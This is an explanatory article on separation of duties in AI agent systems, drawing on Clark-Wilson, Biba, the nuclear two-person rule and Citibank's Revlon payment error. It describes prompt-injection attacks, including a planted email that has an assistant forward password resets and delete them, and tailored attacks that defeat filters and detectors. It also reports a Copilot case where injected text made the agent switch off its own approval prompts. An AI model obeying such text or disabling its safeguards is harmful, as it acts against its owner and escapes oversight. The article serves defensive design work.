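# Separation of duties in multi-component AI agent systems

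## The question: may the part that reads strangers' text also hold the power to act?

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can complete it alone. For example, one clerk at a company approves invoices and another sends the money. Engineers now apply this to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a mail account, a browser or a payment service. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, and text can steer a language model, so a sentence planted in a web page or an email can lead an agent to act in its owner's name. The harm depends on what the agent can do. Designers therefore have to decide whether any single part of the system should both read strangers' text and be able to take consequential actions.

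For example, an email assistant might be connected to its owner's inbox and bank account, with tools to read, send and delete mail and to make payments. The owner might ask it to go through the new mail, pay whatever is due, and list what needs an answer.

### How an email becomes an action

The model reads the inbox only through an ordinary program that runs around it. The model receives one long text, its context, which contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the owner's request. To read the mail, the model outputs a request to use the mail-reading tool. The program carries out that request and adds the new messages to the context, and the model continues from there. If a message is a genuine invoice, the model next outputs a payment request, with the amount and account number copied from the message.

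Suppose one of the messages comes from an attacker. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives the example of a note telling the assistant that its owner wants all password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. The surrounding program adds this note to the context with everything else. If the model treats the note as part of the job, it then outputs a search for password resets, a request to forward them and a request to delete the originals. The program carries out all three because they are in the right format and the assistant's credentials are valid. The mail server processes them as actions by the owner's account, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into any system.

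This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads. Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Databases have a structural defense against that attack, because a program can send the command and the user's data separately. A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. A developer can put markers around the untrusted part and warn the model to ignore any orders inside them, but the markers and the warning are tokens in the same sequence, so they can only make an attack less likely to succeed.

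A developer also cannot simply train the model to ignore every instruction it finds in content. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that agents often need such instructions. A tool's documentation is outside text, and an agent has to act on it to use the tool. An agent summarising one issue in a software project may rightly follow a pointer to another. They distinguish these cases from attacks by where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have poor means of establishing an instruction's source.

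### Components, and what dividing them achieves

A *component* is one model context together with the tools and credentials it can use. *Untrusted content* is any text or image that someone other than the user or operator could have created. For the email assistant, this includes attachments, file names and calendar invitations as well as the body of a message. A *consequential capability* is the power to change something outside the agent or to release private data. Sending, deleting and paying qualify. Displaying an image from the web also qualifies, because loading it makes a web request, and Willison notes that any tool that makes a web request can carry stolen data out.

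The assistant described so far is a single component that both reads the messages and holds the tools. A designer could split it into a reader, which receives the messages and has no consequential capability, and a planner, which receives the owner's request and holds the tools. The channel is whatever the reader may pass to the planner. The attacker's note then sits in the reader's context, where it can at most produce a false report, and the planner cannot follow a sentence that never enters its context. The same model can run in both components, and using a second model adds no protection, because the protection comes from separating the text from the tools. It also depends on the channel, since a reader that forwards whole paragraphs can forward the attack.

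However, two contexts do not give two independent judgements. If a second copy of the model reads the same email and votes on whether it is safe, wording that misleads the first copy will probably mislead the second. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls* (SP 800-53), the US standards agency's catalogue of safeguards, counts filters between security domains as independent when they use different code bases and supporting libraries. By that standard, two copies of one model are not independent. Ordinary mistakes also pass from one context to the other. If the reader misreads 100 dollars as 1,000, a planner that sees only the number cannot detect the error.

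### Least privilege, two keys and the confused deputy

The vocabulary for this question comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which sets out eight design principles. Two of them are easily confused. *Least privilege* means that every program and user should work with the fewest powers the job requires. *Separation of privilege* means that, where feasible, a lock should need two keys, so that different people or programs can hold them. Then, in the paper's words, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects, and prompt injection is one such deception.

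The email assistant shows how least privilege differs from separation of duties. If its only job is to summarise mail, least privilege removes the payment tool and therefore the danger of a false payment. If its job is to read invoices and pay them, least privilege cannot remove either power, because the job requires both. Separation of duties divides the job between components. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned against sharing more mechanisms than necessary, because information could pass through any of them. In an agent system, this warning applies to a notes file or long-term memory that both the reader and the planner can open.

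NIST treats separation of duties (AC-5) and least privilege (AC-6) as separate controls. Under AC-5, an organisation identifies and documents which individuals' duties need separating, then sets access permissions to match. For example, the staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions. The stated aim is to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", and it draws on a long accounting tradition that Clark and Wilson turned into rules for computer systems in 1987. AC-6 explicitly covers software processes that act for users, but AC-5 is about people and roles, so applying it to components is an analogy. The analogy is weaker on collusion, because two clerks have to agree to commit a fraud, whereas an attacker can exploit a reader and a planner together without any agreement between them if the channel connecting them can carry the attacker's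 words.

A third idea from the same literature, the *confused deputy*, describes what goes wrong inside the undivided assistant. A confused deputy is a party tricked into using its authority by someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* traces the name to an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, then let it overwrite the billing data.

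Hardy concluded that the compiler ran on authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred to replace file names with unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and authorise its use, so that the user could have handed over only a file the user was entitled to write. (The literature calls these tokens capabilities, a narrower sense than in "consequential capability".) The email assistant is in a worse position because it receives the attacker's note and the owner's request as one text, whereas the compiler received the user's file name in a slot reserved for it. To choose the right authority for each payment, the model would first have to work out whose sentence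 prompted the payment.

### Measuring attacks: the AgentDojo benchmark

Much of the published evidence on these attacks comes from one test environment, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four settings: an office workspace, a Slack message board, a travel agency and a bank. Each has working tools, a set of ordinary user tasks and a set of attacker goals. In the bank, the user may ask the agent to pay a bill from a text file, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The attacker's text is placed where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in an email or a file. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same setting gave 629 cases from 97 user tasks: 240 for the workspace, 105 for Slack, 140 for travel and 144 for banking. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026)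 puts the number of combinations at over 900.

Fixed code scores each run by inspecting the final state of the simulated world to see whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

Two measures matter most for comparing designs. *Utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking. *Attack success rate* is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Neither measure means much alone, since an agent that refuses to open any mail would have an attack success rate of zero but fail every task that requires reading mail. The benchmark also reports utility under attack, the share of security cases in which the agent finishes the user's task without harmful side effects. In 2024 the best models solved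 fewer than 66 percent of the tasks, and more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models also failed at the attacker's task. Those scores are now out of date, but the benchmark is still in use.

A low attack success rate is little evidence of security if the attack was weak. The 2024 experiments relied on a generic message telling the agent to do the malicious task first. The benchmark's designers warned that anyone can build a defence against one particular attack, and they intended researchers to add attacks tailored to each defence. Researchers mostly did not do this until 2025.

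### Filters and training under pressure

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks chosen for each. Their automated attacks repeatedly generated wordings, scored how close each came to the goal, and used the best to produce the next batch. More than 500 people also attacked by hand in a competition. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the twelve defences were near zero, but tailored attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

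| Defences against injection | How they work | Success of tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark off the trusted text, or repeat the user's task after the untrusted text | Above 95% (as low as 1% for AgentDojo's stock attacks) |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% (2% for stock attacks) |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
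| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a dummy task and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

One winning attack against Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious steps as a credential check that had to come before the user's request. Reminding the model of the user's task doesn't help there, because the text makes the malicious steps look like part of that task. Another text got past a detector by citing a company policy that every rescheduled meeting must be logged by deleting a certain file. This looks like routine office work, so a detector strict enough to catch it would also block a lot of genuine work. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem either. The tailored attacks got past the model and the detectors together, even though the detectors were separate programs, which supports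 the worry about independence.

Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack the detector's confidence score after each try. A stranger writing to someone else's assistant normally gets no such feedback, although an attacker can often practise on a private copy of the same product. Two of the twelve defences concern jailbreaks, in which the user is the adversary, and the success rates are not comparable across defences. The study is strong evidence against relying on filters and training alone, but it leaves open whether separation does better, because none of the twelve defences divides an agent into a reader and a planner.

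Developers' own figures for newer models are more encouraging, at least in some settings. VentureBeat reported results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, an attack failed in all 200 attempts, with no extra safeguards. In a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, direct attacks through chat rarely worked, while attacks that arrived through tools and external content, the kind an email assistant faces, worked more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). When Anthropic tested injection again for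 Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, resistance to instructions hidden in outside content had improved.

### The case for waiting for better models

If this trend continues, the problem might shrink until no redesign is needed. Separation takes work and makes agents less capable, while training now takes less work and reduces ability less than it used to. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) had a model write its own practice tasks and injections, then trained a copy to respond to the attacked version of each task as the original had responded to the clean one. With Gemma, an open model, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.5 to 1.0 percent, and utility dropped by one point. An earlier training method that achieved the same robustness lowered utility by seven points. The remaining risk might also be tolerable, since companies let employees read email even though some of them sometimes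 fall for fraud.

This argument has some merit, particularly where the powers are small. An assistant that can only sort mail into folders probably needs no second component. But Dhouib and colleagues tested RAISED with fixed attacks, written without reference to the model under attack. Attacks of that kind succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2 percent of the time, while tailored attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time. This doesn't show that RAISED would do as badly, but its published result can't rule that out.

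Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works once in a thousand tries would then have about an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once over 200 emails, and emails cost almost nothing. Real attempts are not independent. If they were, attacks on Opus 4.6, which succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on a single try, would have reached 78.6 percent by the eighth attempt instead of the 200th. Some of the tested attacks evidently kept failing however often the testers repeated them. This helps defenders, but 78.6 percent is still a poor result for an agent with access to a bank account.

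Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, expect improvements in models and detectors to remain "heuristic in nature", meaning that they make attacks rarer without ruling any out. Christodorescu and colleagues go further and suspect that provable defences on top of a probabilistic model may be impossible. The disagreement is therefore about how rare successful attacks need to be, which depends on how much harm one could do. The comparison with employees supports both sides, because companies let fallible people read mail but also stop the person who reads an invoice from releasing a large payment alone.

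Better training and separation can in any case work together, since a reader that resists injection sends fewer false reports.

### The strict rule and its weaker relatives

The strict rule is that no component may both read untrusted content and hold a consequential capability. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues come close to it with the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. Unlike the strict rule, their principle would let a component that has read a stranger's email send a message, provided nothing in the email helped cause that action.

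Applying the strict rule to the email assistant leads to something like the Dual LLM pattern, in which the planner never sees untrusted text. The owner can then no longer say "do whatever Anna asks in her last email", because the planner may not read the text that determines the action. Saltzer and Schroeder did not regard their principles as absolute. They wrote that a violation was a symptom of potential trouble and a reason to review the design carefully. Designers of agents have mostly taken a similar view and adopted a weaker rule.

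One weaker version fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a request to send today's schedule to the boss. The agent commits to two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss, and nothing in the calendar can add a third. An injection can still rewrite the body of the email, however. The design protects the control flow (which actions happen, and in what order) but not the data flow (which values go into them). That may be tolerable for a schedule, but with an invoice the exposed value could be the account number.

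Another version limits what the reader can pass on. If it can answer only yes or no to the question "is this an invoice?", its answer may still be wrong but cannot contain an instruction. A malicious file can at most get itself counted as an invoice, which the attacker could also have achieved by sending a real one.

A designer can also leave everything in one component and withdraw some of its powers once it has read untrusted content. The Rule of Two, a guideline from 2025, is an example of this approach. Under a related test, Willison's "lethal trifecta", a system may have any two of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, but not all three. This test is sound for data theft, but it does not cover an assistant that holds no secrets and can still delete files.

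The last version lets the same component read strangers' text and hold the power to act, but asks a person to confirm each sensitive action. The email assistant's owner, for example, would approve or refuse a payment request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues grant that this works in theory, but warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Every confirmation also uses up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

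## Clark and Wilson's 1987 rules for business data

Long before they had computers, businesses had to act on documents from outsiders, such as invoices claiming that money was due. Accountants developed ways to pay the genuine invoices without letting a single dishonest or careless employee pay a false one. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned these practices into rules for computer systems in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprinted the paper in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, along with the findings of 38 specialists who had met to examine it.

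The main US standard for secure computers at the time, the Defense Department's "Orange Book", dealt mostly with keeping secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses usually care more about integrity, meaning that no user, even an authorised one, should be able to change data in a way that loses assets or corrupts the accounts.

### Two mechanisms from bookkeeping

A *well-formed transaction* changes data only in ways that keep it consistent. Bookkeepers used to write in ink and correct mistakes by adding another entry, so any erasure was a sign of fraud. Double-entry bookkeeping adds a stronger check. Writing a cheque to a supplier requires one entry in the cash account and a matching one in accounts payable, the record of what the company owes. If a clerk makes only one of these entries, the books don't balance.

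Balanced books can still be false, because a computer has no way of looking into the warehouse to see whether the recorded stock is there. For this, Clark and Wilson rely on separation of duty. Their example is purchasing, which they divide into four steps:

1. authorising the purchase order
2. recording the arrival of the goods
3. recording the arrival of the invoice
4. authorising payment

Payment should go ahead only if the other three steps are in order. An employee who does all four can order from a fictitious company, record a delivery that never came, enter an invoice and authorise the payment. The entries match and the books balance, but the recorded goods don't exist. If a different person does each step, the fraud fails when the warehouse clerk has no goods to record, unless the clerk is colluding. This separation also catches honest mistakes, such as an invoice for ten crates when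 nine arrived.

### The nine rules

The model has four basic terms. *Constrained data items* are the data whose integrity matters, such as account balances and stock records. *Unconstrained data items* are all other data, including newly typed user input. A *transformation procedure* is a program that changes constrained data, the computer version of a well-formed transaction. A *verification procedure* checks that the constrained data are in a valid state. The University of Texas' *The Clark-Wilson Model* gives the example of a bank, where opening funds plus deposits minus withdrawals should equal the funds on hand.

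Rules C1 to C5 require a person to certify something, usually by inspecting a program, while the computer enforces rules E1 to E4.

Three of the rules keep the data consistent. Under C1, verification procedures must properly establish that the data are valid when the procedures run. Under C2, someone must certify that each transformation procedure leaves valid data valid, and must list the data it may work on. Under E1, the system allows only certified procedures to change constrained data, and each procedure may change only the data on its list.

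Clark and Wilson argue by induction from these rules that the data stay valid. Let *s*₀ be the state of the data when the verification procedure last passed them, so *s*₀ is valid by C1. The next transformation procedure produces *s*₁, which is valid by C2, and by E1 nothing else can change the data in between. The same reasoning applies to each later procedure, so the data are valid after any number of steps. The procedures must run one at a time, or have the same effect as if they did, because the data may be inconsistent halfway through a transaction, when the cash entry exists but the matching entry does not.

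The argument depends on the certification, which the paper says is complex and error-prone and must be repeated after every change to a program. In comments written after the workshop, Clark and Wilson agreed with a critic that regular verification is necessary only because people don't fully trust the rest of the method. Companies with good controls during the year still balance their books every year, so anyone who wants to hide a fraud has to defeat two different procedures.

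Three more rules govern users. The system must keep a list of which user may run which procedure on which data (E2), someone must certify that this list separates duties properly (C3), and the system must check the identity of everyone who tries to run a procedure (E3). C4 requires every procedure to write enough information to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did.

### C5 and E4: outside data, and who certifies

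Rule C5 applies where outside data enter the system. A procedure that takes unconstrained input must "perform only valid transformations, or else no transformations, for any possible value" of that input. A program for entering invoice amounts might turn "1,250.00" into a number and reject "12x50", a negative amount or a paragraph of text. Testing it on a thousand typical invoices would not satisfy the rule, because a fraudster can send an unusual one. The certifier must be sure that the program handles every possible string correctly, which is feasible if it accepts one short number and rejects everything else.

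C5 keeps malformed data out of the accounts, but well-formed data can still be false. Separation of duty is meant to catch false data, for instance by having a second employee compare the invoice with the order.

Under rule E4, only the person with authority to certify a procedure may change the lists of who can run it and on what data, and that person may not run it. Bringing a new procedure into use therefore takes at least two people, and ordinary users cannot loosen the controls they work under. Without the rule, a programmer could write a procedure that pays the programmer's own account, certify it and run it.

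AI agents have already broken this rule. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) cites a 2025 vulnerability in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which a comment in a source file instructed the agent to switch off its own approval prompts and then run a command. The agent could both act and change the controls on its actions, so an attacker could use it to turn off the prompts that protected the user.

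### Biba's model and the problem of data entry

Ten years earlier, Kenneth Biba had proposed a different approach in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Biba gave every program and piece of data an integrity level and described several policies for keeping low-level data from contaminating high-level data. Under *strict integrity*, a program may not read data below its own level or write data above it. Under the *low-water mark* policy, a program may read lower-level data, but its own level then drops to match, and it can no longer write data above that new level. Biba found this "rather disagreeable", because a program that read the wrong file could lose access to its own work until it was restarted.

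Clark and Wilson objected that such a model makes ordinary data entry impossible. An invoice arriving from outside is low-integrity data and the ledger is high-integrity data, so a program that has read the invoice may not write to the ledger. Only a security officer or a specially trusted process could make the entry. Clark and Wilson considered this unrealistic because data entry is the most common task in a business system. Their own model lets a program use low-integrity input to update high-integrity data once someone has certified the program under C5.

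The objection is sound against those two policies but weaker against Biba's third, the *ring policy*, which lets a program read anything and makes it responsible for validating what it reads. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the ring policy assumes that programs can be trusted to process their inputs correctly. Biba wrote that some form of program verification would have to justify that trust. Clark and Wilson made this certification part of their model and limited each program to particular data.

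The same dispute has arisen again over AI agents. Dongol observes that a useful agent violates the classical requirement that untrusted inputs must not influence trusted outputs, because it pays the amount stated on an invoice. A planner that never reads untrusted text roughly follows strict integrity, and an agent that loses its powers after opening an email roughly follows the low-water mark policy. The undivided email assistant follows the ring policy, but without proof that it handles its input correctly.

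### Separation that depends on who did the earlier steps

The simplest way to satisfy C3 is to give each job its own procedures. Data-entry clerks record invoices, purchasing officers check them against the goods and the agreed price, and supervisors authorise payment. Nash and Poland pointed out in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990) that real offices are more flexible. An idle purchasing officer will help enter a backlog of invoices, and a supervisor may check a complicated one. But no one checks an invoice they entered themselves or authorises payment on one they checked.

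Their rule therefore depends on the history of each invoice. A user may carry out a step if the user has permission for that type of step and has carried out no other step on the same invoice. To enforce this, the system gives each invoice a label with a space for each type of step. When someone completes a step, the system writes that person's user ID in the space for that step. Before each new step, it checks that the user's ID is not in any other space on the label. If someone later alters the invoice in a way that invalidates an earlier check, the system can clear the space for that check so that it must be repeated.

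Strict enforcement can delay work when few staff are present. Suppose the only supervisor in the office at lunchtime entered an invoice that morning and so cannot authorise it. Nash and Poland warn that staff will borrow each other's passwords if they have to wait. They would instead let a colleague repeat the entry step and take over responsibility for it, much as one person might cross out a signature on a form and another sign in its place. The supervisor can then authorise the payment.

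Job titles alone cannot express a rule like this, because it depends on what a particular person did to a particular invoice. Nash and Poland therefore defended the full wording of E2, which names individual users and data items. One of the 1987 working groups had wanted to replace users with job functions.

An agent system could likewise record which model context handled each invoice, but a rule applied invoice by invoice would be too weak. A purchasing officer who has entered one supplier's invoice can still check another's impartially, whereas a model context that has read one malicious invoice may contain an instruction to approve the next ten. The system would therefore need to track whether a context has read any untrusted text, as in Biba's low-water mark.

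### The rules applied to an invoice-paying agent

Some companies' agent systems already resemble the purchasing example. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for capturing invoices, validating them, proposing payments and executing payments. Agents listed separately may still share powers, and the nine rules are a way to check whether they do.

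In a simpler system, a reader extracts the details from emailed invoices and a planner requests payments. The constrained data are the supplier list, the purchase orders, the delivery records and the ledger. The emails and their attachments are unconstrained. The transformation procedures are ordinary programs that the two components can call.

| Rule | What it requires of the invoice-paying agent |
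|---|---|
| C1 | A reconciliation program compares the ledger with the bank statement, and staff count the stock |
| C2 | A developer certifies that the payment program updates the cash and supplier accounts together or leaves both alone |
| E1 | Neither component can edit the ledger directly or run arbitrary database commands |
| E2 | The reader may submit draft invoices, and the planner may request payment of invoices that match an order |
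| C3 | Someone confirms that no component can both record an invoice or delivery and release the money |
| E3 | Each component has its own credentials, so the payment program knows which one is calling |
| C4 | Every program logs the source email, the extracted values, the component and the result |
| C5 | An ordinary program checks every value from the reader and rejects anything outside a fixed format |
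| E4 | Neither component can change the programs, the permissions or the approval settings, and whoever certifies the payment program cannot run it |

Most of these rules carry over easily to agent systems because they concern programs and permissions. E3 also helps with the confused deputy problem, since the payment program can reject a request from the reader even if the request is correctly formed. But the program cannot determine whether the planner is acting on the owner's wishes or on an attacker's text, so the planner's input still matters.

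### Where a language model does not fit

C5 is the rule that a language model cannot meet. A model accepts any text, and nobody can certify from its weights that every possible email will produce a valid result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) likewise concludes that security boundaries for agents in general need fixed checks outside the model, because "probabilistic compliance is not security". The model therefore cannot be the transformation procedure. Its output must count as unconstrained data, like the email it came from, and ordinary code must check that output before it reaches the ledger.

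This code can meet C5 only if its input is narrow. A program can check a supplier number, an order number and an amount against a list or a range, but it would need another language model to interpret a paragraph. Typed messages are one way to keep the input narrow. In *Trident* (2026), the only model that reads raw untrusted data must answer in a format fixed beforehand. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) applies the check to the proposed action instead. Its certifier admitted no unsafe action, even when the model had followed an injected instruction.

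What the code checks matters as much as where it runs. Dongol considers an agent that must pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and compares it with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The agent passes the test if, for everything an attacker can make it do, some invoice would lead the reference agent to do the same. Of four example invoices, one is ordinary, one says to change the payee to Mallory, one says to pay Mallory an extra £1,000, and one says to delete Bob's email afterwards. The test rejects the extra payment and the deletion because no invoice could make the reference agent do either. It accepts the change of payee because the reference agent would also pay Mallory if an invoice named her as payee.

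A changed payee is the most obvious invoice fraud. *A2AS* (2025) describes a case in which hidden text in a genuine-looking invoice makes a finance assistant replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. Under Clark and Wilson's rules, the payment program would ignore the account number on the invoice and use the one in the supplier list, which is constrained data. It would also mark the order as paid, because the supplier list alone does not prevent a second payment to an approved supplier. Changing a supplier's bank details then becomes a separate sensitive procedure, which the component that reads the supplier's emails should not be able to run.

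A sample company policy in *TRACE* (2026) shows how separation of duty can catch a well-formed but false invoice. For professional services under $50,000, the policy requires checks against the approved-vendor list and the contract, a three-way match between purchase order, receipt and invoice, and a manager's approval. The three-way match works because an outside attacker normally writes only the invoice. If the agent takes its delivery records from emailed delivery notes, the attacker can write two of the three documents, and the match gives much less protection.

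A drawback of these controls is that they send irregular cases to a person, although handling such cases is a large part of the reason for using a language model. For example, an invoice fails the checks if it comes from a new supplier or lists nine crates when the order was for ten.

They also do little where the agent has to exercise judgement. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that untrusted data can sway a decision even when the model doesn't mistake it for a command. A consultant's invoice might describe the work so persuasively that the reader answers "yes" when asked whether it fulfils the contract. The answer has the right format, but no program can certify that it is true. Clark and Wilson recognised a similar limit in their comments after the workshop. Their model works best when the data describe something people can check in the outside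 world, such as warehouse stock, and they gave forecasts as an example of data that nobody can check until later. For the invoice, the best check is probably to ask the employee who received the work.

### Collusion and random assignment

Clark and Wilson write that separation of duty gives protection except when employees collude. Auditors normally assume that nobody is colluding when they certify a system as correct. To make collusion harder, the 1987 paper proposes choosing at random who carries out a step, so that "any proposed collusion is safe only by chance". For example, if a dishonest buyer has one accomplice among ten approvers, a false invoice has only a one in ten chance of reaching the accomplice.

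Choosing at random among ten copies of the same model would achieve much less, because the copies share their weaknesses. Clark and Wilson faced a related problem with people, since a computer cannot easily tell whether two user accounts belong to the same person. They suggested requiring two people to register each new user. With agents, two accounts may be distinct and properly registered even though the same model makes the decisions in both.

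In later comments, Clark and Wilson favoured giving the steps to people with conflicting motives over having two people repeat the same task. A workshop group likewise thought it stronger to reach a result by two independent processes than to do the same check twice. For an invoice, that means comparing it with the warehouse's delivery record instead of having a second model reread it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), which names Biba and Clark and Wilson as predecessors, applies a similar standard to what an agent remembers. Data gain authority only when at least two independent parties support them, and independence requires separate authenticated channels or separate administrative domains. The warehouse's delivery record would count as independent support for an invoice, unlike a second email from the invoice's sender.

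## Two-person approval in weapons handling and banking

In Clark and Wilson's purchasing example, each employee does a different step. Weapons units and banks often put two people on the same step instead, one to act and one to watch or approve. This is the easiest kind of separation to add to an AI agent. The component that reads strangers' email can keep its payment tool, but a second model or a person must approve each payment. The protection depends on whether that second party would notice a bad payment.

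### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The US military does not normally let anyone work on a nuclear weapon alone. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) calls this rule the Two-Person Concept. It is meant to stop a lone individual from performing "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon, a weapon system or certain critical components, so it covers mistakes as well as sabotage.

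Units mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. To count towards the two, a person must have passed a reliability screening, completed the safety training and been assigned to the task. They must also know the task's safety requirements and be able to "promptly detect" an incorrect act. An observer who doesn't know which cable is right may deter theft but cannot catch a technician's mistake in connecting the wrong one. A team member who sees something wrong must act at once to stop it and then report it.

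Under the instruction, a violation occurs whenever someone alone in the zone had the chance to tamper with a weapon, and the unit must report it even if nothing happened. A team member may go out of sight, for instance into a lavatory, if that space gives no access to the weapon. The same standard suits software, where a component should be judged by what it could do if an attacker took control of it.

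Two people who hold only interim certification cannot form a team, and the guards who control entry to a zone cannot team up with anyone inside it. The instruction also allows only a two-person team to install tamper-evident seals on weapons, and it bars the people who store and account for the seals from installing them.

Two qualified people could still collude. Hardware that doesn't depend on either person's judgement partly addresses this risk. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), land-based missiles need specific coded inputs before launch, and warheads usually contain a device that needs a code before arming can begin. Two conspirators without the codes would face another obstacle, although the manual describes the warhead devices only as delaying an unauthorised detonation.

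The two-person rule requires at least one extra trained and screened person for every task. The Air Force allows exceptions when a weapon's own safety rules authorise them, or when an emergency immediately threatens people or the weapon. A war exercise doesn't count as an emergency.

### Maker-checker approval in banks

Banks use a similar rule for payments, called maker-checker or "four eyes". One employee, the maker, enters a payment, and another, the checker, reviews it before the bank releases the money. A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice to pay a friend, and the checker may catch a wrong amount or account number.

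The checker usually works from what the maker has entered, so this arrangement is weaker than the purchasing example, where the warehouse clerk has to find actual goods. If both employees misunderstand the form, both will think a wrong entry is right, and a third employee with the same misunderstanding won't catch the error, as happened at Citibank in August 2020.

### How three people approved Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

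Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them to the lenders. On August 11, Revlon wanted to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest. The remaining principal, about $894 million, was not due for another three years. *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes what followed in detail, drawing largely on the trial judge's findings.

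A few lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one that day, so Citibank had to rebuild the old loan in its records without them. The easiest and perhaps only way to do this in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff would then direct the principal to a "wash account", which kept the money inside the bank.

Flexcube sent every payment out by wire unless the user overrode that default. To override it for the principal, the bank's manual required staff to enter the wash account in the PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND fields. The maker filled in only PRINCIPAL. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes in *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan* that the resulting screen clearly showed the principal going to an internal account.

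Citibank required "six-eye" approval, meaning that three people had to review the transaction. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, a contractor, and the final approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed that filling in the PRINCIPAL field was enough to send the principal to the wash account. At 5:45 p.m. the maker emailed the checker that the principal was going there. The checker reviewed the entry, agreed, and wrote the same to the approver, who replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

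The software then showed the checker one more warning, "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank," and asked whether to continue. The warning did not show an amount, or whether the funds were interest, principal or both. The checker expected the interest to leave the bank, so the warning looked correct, and the checker clicked "YES". Citibank wired the lenders the $7.8 million in interest and, from its own funds, the $894 million in principal.

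An hour later the maker circulated screenshots that listed both sums under "Amount Paid", but still believed that the larger sum had gone to the wash account.

The checker found the mistake the next morning during a routine comparison of the previous day's incoming and outgoing money. The staff first blamed the software. The approver warned colleagues that the wash account setting was not working, and learned only later that day that they had left two fields unset.

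Citibank asked for the money back that afternoon. Some lenders returned about $385 million, but ten investment managers, acting for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million. Lenders and investors understood Revlon to be deeply insolvent, and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so the lenders had not expected the full repayment they received. The trial court let them keep it in February 2021. The appeals court overturned that judgment in September 2022, because the managers had notice of the mistake and the loan was not yet due. Citibank settled with all ten in December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

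### Why the third check added nothing

The three people at Citibank acted honestly and followed every step, but they did not form a team by the Air Force's standard, because none of them could have detected this error. Each checked that the principal was meant to stay in the bank, which was true, but not what the software would do with the settings on the screen. The checker had also assured the approver in writing that the principal was going to the wash account, which made it easier for the approver to agree than to investigate.

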